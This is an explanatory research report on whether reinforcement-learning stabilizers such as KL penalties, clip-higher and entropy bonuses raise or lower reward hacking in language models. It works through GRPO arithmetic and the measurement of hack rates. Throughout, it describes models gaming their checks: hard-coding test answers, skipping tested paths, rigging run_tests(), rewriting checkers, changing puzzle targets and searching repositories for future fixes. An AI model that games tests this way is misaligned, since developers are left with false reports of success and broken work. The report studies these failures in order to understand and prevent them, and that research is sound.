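# Whether techniques that stabilize reinforcement learning raise or lower reward hacking in language models

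## Language-model reinforcement learning, collapse and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes answers, a procedure scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers run it after the model has learned to produce text, to teach skills such as solving competition math problems or fixing software bugs. The scoring procedure may be a neural network trained on human preferences (a reward model), a second language model prompted to act as a judge, or a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs a test suite.

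Reinforcement learning on a language model can fail because the optimization breaks down, which is called collapse. It can also run smoothly but teach the model to collect the score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Engineers have developed changes to the training algorithm, which this report calls stabilizers, to deal with collapse. Their effect on reward hacking is much less clear.

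### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a mainstream algorithm for this stage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a less compute-intensive relative of an older method, PPO. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of training an additional network, as PPO does, to estimate how well a response is going.

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses, and it generates each response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an arithmetic prompt with a known answer, the training program samples a group of responses, called rollouts, from the policy. A checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two rollouts in a group of eight are right, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43.

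The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. That comes to roughly +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in a rollout inherits the rollout's advantage, and the optimizer changes the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy then produces the rollouts for the next step. (*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and made a single update after each round of sampling; many later systems make several.)

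If all eight rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens when the problem is far too hard or far too easy, or when the rollouts are nearly the same text.

The reward is also the only measure of quality in the calculation. If one of the two rewarded rollouts solved the problem and the other got the point some other way, both have an advantage of +1.73, and the update reinforces both.

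### Probability ratio, entropy and KL divergence

When the optimizer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, the policy drifts away from the version that wrote them. The probability ratio measures the drift for a single token:

r = π_θ(token | context) / π_old(token | context)

Here π_θ is the current policy, π_old is the policy that sampled the rollout, and the context is the prompt plus everything written so far. A token whose probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.55 has a ratio of 1.1. GRPO multiplies the ratio r by the advantage A and applies clipping, so that each token contributes min(r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A) to the objective. With the usual ε of 0.2, making a token with a positive advantage more probable stops increasing the objective once its probability is 20 percent higher than at sampling time. For a token with a negative advantage, making it less probable stops increasing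 the objective once its probability is 20 percent lower.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of the i-th token in the vocabulary. With two equally likely tokens H is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), with a 90/10 split it is 0.33, and with one certain token it is 0. Researchers average it over many positions and use it as a stand-in for variety. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls it a direct proxy for the diversity of reasoning paths a model can sample. There is some measurement behind this: Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found a strong positive correlation between entropy and the diversity of responses over the course of training.

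The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_θ(token) log [π_θ(token) / π_ref(token)]

with the sum running over the vocabulary. π_ref is the reference model, a fixed model that is usually the one from which training started. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the policy now splits it 90/10, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. The probability ratio compares the policy with its own very recent past, so a policy can keep every ratio close to 1 and still, over thousands of steps, end up a long way from the reference model.

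### Collapse

Collapse is a loss of output variety, or a sudden fall in reward, that the optimization itself causes. It can happen with a perfectly good reward. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,096 mathematics problems with verified answers, and gave a reward of 1 or 0 according to whether the model's answer matched. In such systems one piece of software samples the rollouts and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. A correction called importance sampling weights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities. When the team removed it, training collapsed rapidly and entropy dropped sharply. With the correction in place, training on the same problems with the same checker was stable, so the reward cannot have been at fault. (The team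 had deliberately run the sampling software at low numerical precision, as a stress test. A milder mismatch might do less damage.)

In early runs for *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. Such groups tend to earn identical rewards, which yield no update by the arithmetic above. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that once entropy is near zero, the training data does little to change the model's behaviour.

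Runs can also fail because entropy explodes instead of collapsing. In one such failure, described in *LongCat-Next* (2026), the gradients surged and the reward declined. The paper traces the failure to a few tokens, sometimes only one in a sequence, whose probability was above 0.4 in the sampling software but as low as 0.01 in the training software.

### Reward hacking

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the developer wants, from the proxy reward, which the training program can compute. A proxy is an exact reward if it is given only when the model has done the intended task, and a gameable reward if some responses can earn it without doing the task. An exploit is a way of earning the reward without doing the task, and reward hacking is the use of an exploit, whether or not the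 model describes it as one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from across machine learning and describes the pattern as satisfying the letter of a task without solving it as desired.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes a small experiment with a very simple reward that the model can game. The model must turn six digits into twelve by a rule stated in the prompt, but the checker compares only the last two digits of the answer. A response with the first ten digits wrong and the last two correct therefore gets the same reward as a fully correct one.

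Coding offers more consequential cases, because the usual reward is for passing a test suite, which covers only some of what the code should do. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined recorded bug-fix attempts that developers had used to train an open coding model. The developers had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. One patch looked for the exact path string used in the test and skipped it. Another recognized the test's random seeds and returned hard-coded answers. Rajan ran 873 attempts alongside the reference fixes, and a language-model reviewer judged 6.9 percent to be wrong despite passing the tests. Estimates from other model reviews ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 percent, and no human labelled the cases. The developers used the tests to select examples for the model to imitate, not for reinforcement learning, but an update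 on test results would have reinforced the same patches.

Hacking of this sort occurs in real training. Rajan cites earlier studies in which models learned it in production coding environments and then misbehaved more broadly. Finished models may also show signs of it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models hard problems in a sealed environment and found that nearly every model tried to recover the answer by searching the repository's history for the future fix or the disk for a newer copy of the source. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but evaluating finished models cannot establish it.

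The hack rate is the share of all rollouts that use an exploit, and the hack share is the share of rewarded rollouts that do. In the group of eight rollouts above, with one honest success and one exploit, the hack rate is one in eight and the hack share is one half. Onset is the training step at which the hack rate first passes a stated threshold.

Collapse is normally visible in the entropy or reward curve, but reward hacking raises the reward just as successful training does, so detecting it requires a separate measure of performance on the true task. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

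### The four stabilizers and the rewards behind them

A KL penalty lowers the objective by β times the policy's divergence from the reference model, to keep the policy near its starting point. Clip-higher raises only the upper clipping bound, ε_high, so that an improbable token with a positive advantage can gain probability faster, which is meant to prevent entropy collapse. An entropy bonus adds α times the policy's entropy to the objective, which directly favors varied outputs and so discourages the policy from settling early on one kind of answer. Corrections for off-policy data (rollouts from a model that differs from the one being updated) reweight, limit or discard tokens according to how much the two models' probabilities differ, to prevent the kind of breakdown that Zheng and colleagues produced.

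Of the four stabilizers, only the KL penalty was originally meant in part to prevent reward hacking, and it is the one that recent training recipes most readily omit. *DeepSeekMath* describes it as the standard remedy for over-optimization of a learned reward model, a form of reward hacking, and used such a model to train on mathematics questions. Several developers dropped the penalty when they moved to checking answers by rule. *DAPO* left it out on the ground that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also omitted it.

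Developers tuned the other three mostly on mathematics problems with answer checking. Jin and colleagues used this setup in their experiments on clipping and entropy bonuses, as did Zheng and colleagues for off-policy corrections and *DAPO* for clip-higher.

Answer checking only approximates an exact reward. On mathematics, according to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99 percent of the answers they accept are right. Their recall is between 0.86 and 0.93 on average, so they reject 7 to 14 percent of correct answers. On 500 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) counted 52 false rejections by a rule-based checker and no false acceptances. One rejected answer was 0.028672, where the expected answer was the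 equivalent fraction. A language-model judge wrongly accepted 168 answers on the same 500 problems.

For reward hacking, the direction of a checker's errors matters more than their size. A policy can exploit a checker that accepts wrong answers, whereas one that rejects correct answers only slows learning and adds noise. False acceptances occur even in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a checker that accepted any answer off by one whenever the correct value was 10,000 or more. A policy can learn to exploit such a flaw because it is consistent. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites work in which the pattern of false acceptances, more than their overall rate, determined whether training merely stalled or collapsed. Many mathematics reward functions also include a separate reward for putting the answer in a required format, which a model can earn even when the answer is wrong.

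Test suites for code are much less exact, and how much less depends on which model is attacking them. Rajan asked language models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 22.4 percent of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt, averaged 57.8 percent. A suite that is effectively exact for a weak policy may therefore be gameable by a stronger one. Training on a suite that can be gamed does not necessarily do damage, however. Rajan also cites a preregistered GRPO comparison on short Python problems that found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out tasks.

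### Three possible effects on hacking

Experiments with nearly exact rewards can show that a stabilizer prevents collapse, but they leave very little hacking to observe. With a gameable reward, the same stabilizer could lower the amount of hacking, raise it, or change only when it starts. If it changes the amount, the hack rate should settle at a different level than in an otherwise identical run without the stabilizer. If it changes only the timing, both runs should settle at the same level. In a short experiment, a delay can easily look like a reduction, because the run may end before hacking starts.

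If stabilizers have no effect on reward hacking, developers can work on stability and hacking separately. They can choose clipping bounds and entropy coefficients on mathematics, where experiments are easy to score, and deal with hacking by repairing tests and rewards. If stabilizers do affect hacking, a value of ε_high chosen to keep a mathematics run stable would also influence how often a coding model learns to cheat its tests, and developers would not have seen that effect in the mathematics run.

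## How a policy finds an exploit and how training spreads it

Reward hacking develops in three stages, and a stabilizer can affect it only by changing something in one of them. First, the policy must write an exploit by chance in a sampled rollout (discovery). The update must then raise the exploit's probability enough for the policy to write it again (first reinforcement). Finally, the exploit must become more common relative to honest attempts, both on the prompt where it first appeared and on others (spread). Prime Intellect, a company that runs reinforcement learning in many domains, argues in its post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) for studying hacking as a product of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. A loophole in the reward makes hacking possible, but a run can end before the exploit completes all three stages.

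### Discovery

If each rollout contains the exploit with probability p, the chance that at least one of N rollouts contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the probability p that a rollout contains the exploit is 0.00001, and the program samples 1,024 rollouts at each step. The chance of sampling the exploit in a single step is about 1 percent. Over 100 steps the policy writes 102,400 rollouts, and the chance of at least one exploit is about 64 percent. If p is 0.00002, that chance is about 87 percent. When p is this small, the chance depends only on the product of p and the total number of rollouts, N, so doubling p has the same effect as doubling the batch size or the length of the run. The median wait for the first exploit is 68 steps when p is 0.00001 and 34 steps when p is 0.00002.

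The formula holds p fixed, but p changes during training, and a stabilizer could affect how. Entropy collapse usually makes rare behaviors rarer. If p starts at 0.00001 and halves every 20 steps, the policy has a 26 percent chance of ever writing the exploit, however long the run lasts. If a stabilizer keeps p from decaying, that chance keeps rising as the run continues. A KL penalty pulls p toward its value in the reference model, so it can keep p from falling as well as from rising.

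This is a calculation rather than a measurement, and it leaves out the fact that extra entropy need not raise p for any particular exploit. A policy can become more varied by rewording its solutions without becoming more likely to tamper with a test.

Experiments show that N, the number of rollouts sampled per prompt, can affect when hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran GRPO 325 times on programming exercises from the website LeetCode, using two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In most runs, the prompt stated that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the code but did not show the function. A program earned the reward if it passed either the real tests or a run_tests() that the model had written. Deng and colleagues defined onset as a hack rate of 50 percent. Sampling more rollouts per prompt (they tried 16, 32 and 64) could make onset earlier,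 which they attribute to a better chance of discovering the hack. That is plausible, but a larger group also changes the size of the first reinforcement, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### First reinforcement

Suppose k of the G rollouts for a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so the GRPO advantage of a rewarded rollout is

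(1 − k/G) ÷ (√(k(G − k))/G) = (G − k)/√(k(G − k)) = √((G − k)/k)

| Rewarded rollouts in the group (k) | Advantage of each, G = 8 | Advantage of each, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 |

On a prompt that the policy cannot solve, a single exploit in a group of eight rollouts has an advantage of 2.65. If three of the other rollouts solve the task honestly, the exploit's advantage is 1. If the other seven solve it, the exploit gets no reinforcement.

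Hard prompts therefore favor exploits, for more than one reason. The advantage is larger, and no honest success shares in it. The seven honest failures each have an advantage of −0.38, so the update makes those attempts less likely while it makes the exploit more likely. Until the exploit appears, such a prompt contributes nothing to training. (Dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal, would keep this group from the moment the exploit appears.)

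Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The exploit then has an advantage of 0.875 when it is the only success in its group and 0.5 when three honest attempts also succeed. Training still reinforces the exploit more on hard prompts, but by a factor of 1.75 instead of 2.65.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the reward. Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, give an example from training on geometry problems, where a wrong answer earned 0.1 if it was in the required format and 0 if it was not. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is in the required format, that one has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer. Park and Chang found that groups with rewards of only 0 and 0.1 kept appearing into the middle and later stages of training. A developer may therefore give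 an easily gamed component a small weight to limit its influence, yet on hard prompts it may have as much influence as the main reward.

Some indirect evidence suggests that hard prompts matter in practice. Deng and colleagues compared several orders of the training problems and found that reward hacking began earlier when the easy problems came first than it did under many of the alternatives. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where correct rollouts are scarce and compete less with the exploit. They did not test this explanation, and changing the order of problems also changes much else in a run.

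At this stage, a stabilizer could change the advantage itself by setting the group size or choosing which groups to keep. It could also change how far one update moves the policy for a given advantage, as clipping does by limiting that movement.

### Spread

Reinforcing an exploit once is rarely enough to make it spread. Suppose the first update multiplies the exploit's probability by ten, from 0.00001 to 0.0001. With 1,024 rollouts per step, the policy will take about ten steps on average to produce the exploit again, and updates on other rollouts may undo the gain in the meantime. Once the probability reaches about 0.001, the exploit appears about once per step on average and is reinforced regularly. Below that level, whether it spreads depends heavily on chance, so one run may learn the exploit while another with identical settings does not.

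Growth slows as the exploit becomes common, because the advantage shrinks as k rises. Once all eight rollouts for a prompt use the exploit, that prompt no longer changes the policy, and the reward does nothing to return the policy to the task. Before that point, an honest success and an exploit in the same group have equal advantages, so whichever the policy writes more often receives more total reinforcement. A stabilizer could slow this growth or keep honest solutions common enough to compete with the exploit.

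An exploit can also spread to prompts on which the policy has never tried it, because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to their runs to estimate how strongly hacking on one problem raises hacking on the others. One of the three problems with the largest estimated effect was about coloring a grid, and the model's program for it returned memorized answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

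The exploit that spreads is not always the most common one at the start. In a second environment, Deng and colleagues showed the model a few example tests and accepted any program that passed them. At first, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and clear cases of hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A higher initial hack rate also did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Prime Intellect had found the initial frequency informative, so its usefulness as a predictor probably depends on the environment.

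### What has to be in the model beforehand

A policy can discover an exploit in a run of realistic length only if p is not too close to zero, and the starting value of p depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for studying this dependence, based on the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the function that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both and gets the reward if the checking function returns True. The model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, but also by changing the target or rewriting the checker. The researchers could measure true success on every rollout by checking the arithmetic, and they kept that measure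 out of the training reward.

The first experiment used GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt, to train eight off-the-shelf models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then took the models that had not hacked and trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the checker, as developers commonly do. About 1.2 percent of the solutions, fewer than 200, had passed only because o4-mini cheated, which it occasionally did when it could not solve the puzzle.

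After fine-tuning, the models' hack rates were still near zero. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80 to 90 percent, and their true success fell as hacking increased. Llama3.1-8B never learned to hack, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. In a control with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, so fine-tuning in general is unlikely to explain it.

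The examples also seem to have determined which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's examples, rewrote the checker in almost every hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not seen them, always changed the target. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it failed several times, found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 makes 175, and set the target to 175.

*Countdown-Code* shows that a little prior exposure can be enough for hacking to emerge, but EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that hacking can be hard to produce without the right starting model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own exploitable checker, and a secure checker served for comparison. The group trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits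 and the hyperparameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the cases in it were genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker tests missed.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen3 in fewer than 5 percent. The rate without the request sets p in ordinary training, so p can differ greatly between models that are about equally able to hack.

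Deng and colleagues got even smaller Qwen3 models to hack, so the model family cannot be the whole explanation. Their main environment offered one exploit that worked on all 992 problems and took a few lines of code. EleutherAI divided 26 exploits among about 750 problems, so a policy that found one could reuse it on perhaps 30 problems. This probably limited the spread of hacking at least as much as the choice of model did, though neither group tested this. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also reports hacking without any prompting in an environment where a single trick, rewriting the tests, was available. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports consistent hacking across a range of models and hyperparameters.

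*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes a wider disagreement over whether a trained model inherits its hacking from the base model or whether reinforcement learning amplifies it. The answer matters for stabilizers. If training doesn't change the proportion of exploits among rewarded responses, there is no change for a stabilizer to speed up or slow down. If training amplifies exploits, how much it amplifies them could depend on the algorithm.

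*Countdown-Code* supports both accounts, since supervised training successfully introduced the hacking and reinforcement learning then increased it. Comparisons of finished models tend to suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking, but they are weaker evidence. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with automatically checked rewards, such as GPT-5 and Olmo3, listed the answers for individual examples when asked to find a general rule. They did not see this in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, but the two groups of models differ in many other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of more closely related models. On a benchmark of hacking through tool use, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, while R1-Zero, which was made by training DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent.

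### Measuring hacking in two runs

To measure how a stabilizer affects reward hacking, a researcher trains with and without it and compares how often the model hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that even the complete record of training can be insufficient to determine which accepted responses were correct, so the researcher needs a separate label for each rollout. The measured rate depends on the labelling rule. Deng and colleagues counted a rollout as a hack if it contained a rigged run_tests(), even when the program itself was correct. Khalifa and colleagues counted only rollouts that passed the checker but failed the puzzle. Rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable, although each rule works for comparing runs within one environment.

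*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of a hack rate state the unit counted, the number of independent runs, the rule for judging exploits, and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against hacking, includes a useful control run in an environment without the loophole. This run indicates how well the policy would have learned the task.

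A change that delays reward hacking may not lower its final rate. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed cheating, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80 percent in every case, and the share of cheating examples affected only how soon it got there. With 5 percent cheating examples, the hack rate levelled off at about 19 percent in Qwen2.5-3B and about 40 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, while the larger shares led to rates of 45 to 52 percent. If the researchers had stopped all the runs early, the smallest share would have seemed to reduce hacking in all three models.

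If a run ends before onset, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset. This is convenient, but it treats a run that would never have reached onset the same as one that would have reached it just after training stopped.

Hack rate and hack share can move in opposite directions. Suppose an unstable run earns the reward on 20 percent of its rollouts, half of them through exploits, which gives a hack rate of 10 percent and a hack share of 50 percent. If a stabilized run earns the reward on 80 percent of its rollouts and uses an exploit on 15 percent of all rollouts, the hack rate is higher but the hack share falls to about 19 percent. Khalifa and colleagues prefer the share, at least for testing finished models on new problems, because a model that fails every visible test has a hack rate of zero, and that is no evidence that it would resist an exploit. A comparison of stabilizers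 also needs the rate, which better measures how much hacking a training run contains.

The hack share can also mislead when it is pooled over prompts. For example, a policy might earn the reward 80 percent of the time on an easy prompt, with exploits making up 5 percent of those successes, and 10 percent of the time on a hard prompt, with exploits making up half. The pooled share is then 10 percent. If training raises the reward rate to 100 percent on both prompts without changing the mix of successes on either, the pooled share rises to 27.5 percent. Li and colleagues calculated that this effect alone raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in their environment. A stabilizer that helps the policy earn rewards on hard prompts can therefore seem to encourage hacking when it has only given those prompts more weight in the pooled share. Calculating the share for each prompt and then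 averaging avoids this problem.

The measured hacking rate also depends on sampling settings. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96.3 percent of puzzles when it always took the most probable token and on 85.0 percent when it sampled at a temperature of 1. An entropy bonus changes how spread out the policy's probabilities are, so a fair comparison of training with and without one should measure hacking under both settings.

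All these measurements vary between seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Li and colleagues trained a very small transformer on single-digit multiplication with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer on every problem. In one setting, the hack share started at about 0.13 and ended between 0.02 and 0.56 across ten seeds, with a mean of 0.16 and a median of 0.11. They calculated each update from all 100 possible answers instead of a sample, so chance discoveries of the wrong answer cannot explain the spread.

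In larger models, luck also affects when reward hacking begins. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes with ten seeds, then repeatedly used five of each recipe's runs to estimate the median onset in the other five. The estimates were off by 24 percent on average, and the recipe rankings from the two sets of runs had a correlation of only 0.67.

In the discovery formula, doubling p raised the chance of discovery within 100 steps from 64 to 87 percent. A researcher counting the runs in which the policy finds the exploit would need about 50 runs with the stabilizer and 50 without to detect that difference reliably. Comparing one run of each can reveal only a very large effect on hacking.

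### Runs that learn at different speeds

Two runs at the same step may have learned very different amounts, so one option is to compare them at the same training reward. Park and Chang did this in a study of replay, which stores past groups of rollouts and trains on them again. They measured entropy collapse, but the method also applies to hacking.

One experiment trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model in three ways: with 256 new groups per step, with 256 new groups plus 128 replayed ones, and with 384 new groups. In the replay run, entropy took 237 steps after the training score first reached 0.40 to fall to 0.03 and stay there for ten consecutive log entries. In the run with 384 new groups, it took 207 steps. The replay run also reached 0.40 earlier, so slow learning cannot explain why its entropy collapsed later than the other run's.

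The conclusion still depends on the choice of control. The run with 256 new groups took 318 steps, more than either of the others. Park and Chang consider the run with 384 groups the stricter control because, like the replay run, it divides each step into six updates, while the run with 256 groups makes four. Replay took the most updates in total (steps times updates per step), with 1,422 compared with 1,242 for 384 groups and 1,272 for 256. With one run of each kind, though, these differences could easily be due to chance.

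Matching runs by reward has another problem when the reward can be hacked, because hacking raises it. Suppose two runs have each reached a reward of 0.6, one by solving 55 percent of its tasks and hacking 5 percent, the other by solving 30 percent and hacking 30 percent. The comparison correctly shows that the second run gets more of its reward from exploits, but the two runs have not learned the same amount. To compare when hacking starts in runs that learn at different speeds, it is safer to match them on true task success, or on a reward that both reached before either began to hack.

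Collapse distorts the comparison between stabilized and unstabilized runs most. If a policy collapses before it discovers the exploit, its hack rate stays near zero because it has stopped learning, and the run looks safer than a stabilized one.

A stabilizer that doesn't change p, the chance that a single rollout finds the exploit, can still increase hacking by keeping the run going. With p at 0.00001 and 1,024 rollouts a step, a run that collapses at step 100 has had a 64 percent chance of finding the exploit, while a stabilized run that continues to step 400 has a 98 percent chance. The difference comes entirely from the extra 300 steps of sampling, since both runs have the same chance by step 100. A developer who adopts the stabilizer to train longer does face a higher risk of hacking, but any other way of reaching step 400 with the same p would carry the same risk.

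If a policy collapses after it finds an exploit, it can instead get stuck using that exploit. Khalifa and colleagues interpret the 96.3 percent hack rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a form of collapse onto a single stereotyped response. With a stabilizer that prevented this collapse, the policy would still sample some honest solutions, but the reward would not favor them if the checker accepted both honest solutions and exploits.

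## What a KL penalty preserves in theory

When a checker accepts both honest solutions and exploits, a KL penalty could still favor honest solutions, because it penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, which may write them much more often. For a given reward and coefficient β, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty produces honest solutions and exploits in the same proportion as the reference model on each prompt. Training often doesn't reach this policy, particularly when β is small.

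### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where y runs over all possible responses and r(y) is the reward for response y. The policy that maximizes it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

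β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

For two responses y₁ and y₂, the constant Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the two responses have the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their odds match the reference model's for any β. (Adding an entropy bonus would change these odds.) Li and colleagues therefore describe training at this optimum as a filter. It moves probability from rejected responses to accepted ones without changing the relative probabilities of the accepted ones.

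Suppose the reference model solves a task honestly 2 percent of the time, uses an exploit 0.1 percent of the time and otherwise fails. With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula gives these results:

| | Honest success | Exploit (hack rate) | Failure | Hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.00% | 0.10% | 97.90% | 4.8% |
| β = 1 | 5.25% | 0.26% | 94.49% | 4.8% |
| β = 0.5 | 13.03% | 0.65% | 86.32% | 4.8% |
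| β = 0.1 | 95.04% | 4.75% | 0.21% | 4.8% |
| β = 0.01 | 95.24% | 4.76% | about 0% | 4.8% |

The penalty limits how much probability moves to rewarded responses but does not change how that probability is divided among them. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts both the hack rate and the rate of honest success to about a seventh of their earlier values, so the lower hack rate alone does not show that the penalty is a successful defense.

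β hardly matters in this example when it is below 0.1. Moving all the probability onto rewarded responses, in their original proportions, requires a divergence of log(1/0.021), or 3.86. At β = 0.01, the penalty for this is 0.04, while the average reward rises by 0.98. The penalty matters more when rewarded responses are rarer, because moving all the probability onto them requires a larger divergence.

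GRPO weakens the penalty further. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is at most 0.5 for a pass/fail reward, but does not rescale β. In large groups, this has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation, so a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.05 or less.

Preserving the reference model's odds of an exploit relative to an honest solution does not prevent hacking on a prompt that the model cannot solve honestly. If the only rewarded response is an exploit with a probability of 0.00001 under the reference model, exploits make up 100 percent of rewarded responses both before and after training. The optimal policy uses the exploit in 18 percent of all responses at β = 0.1 and in more than 99.9 percent at β = 0.05.

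### How firmly a small penalty holds the mix

At β = 0, the objective doesn't favor any mix of rewarded responses over another. A policy that always solves the task and one that always uses the exploit both have an average reward of 1, so which one results depends on the course of training.

A small positive β makes one mix the best, but only by a small margin. In the example, a policy that always uses the exploit has a divergence of log(1/0.001), or 6.91. The optimal policy keeps the original mix, with a hack share of 4.8 percent, and has a divergence of 3.86. At β = 0.01 their scores are about 0.93 and 0.96, so a policy that had drifted to the exploit would gain only 0.03 by returning to the original mix.

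The formula also assumes that the policy can set its probabilities on each prompt independently, which a model with shared parameters cannot do. Real training may therefore not keep the reference model's mix, and experiments on whether it does have produced conflicting results.

### Evidence for inheritance and for amplification

One group of studies suggests that a trained model inherits its hacking from the base model, as the formula predicts. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the preregistered comparison of Python training that Rajan cites, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 short tasks. Five runs used the original tests for reward, about three per task, and five used a separate, automatically generated set of about a hundred tests per task.

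In the runs with the weak tests, 14.5 percent of rewarded programs failed the larger, stronger set in the first quarter of training, and 15.2 percent did in the last quarter. This share also stayed flat in a second model family and fell slightly in a third, and doubling the length of training did not raise it. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang sampled programs from them, kept those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger set, and looked for the characteristic wrong outputs of 11 persistent errors. Nine of the 11 appeared at least as often as after training.

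These runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't have kept the mix stable. Amplification was also possible, because in about 12 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stronger tests, and these programs received all the positive advantage.

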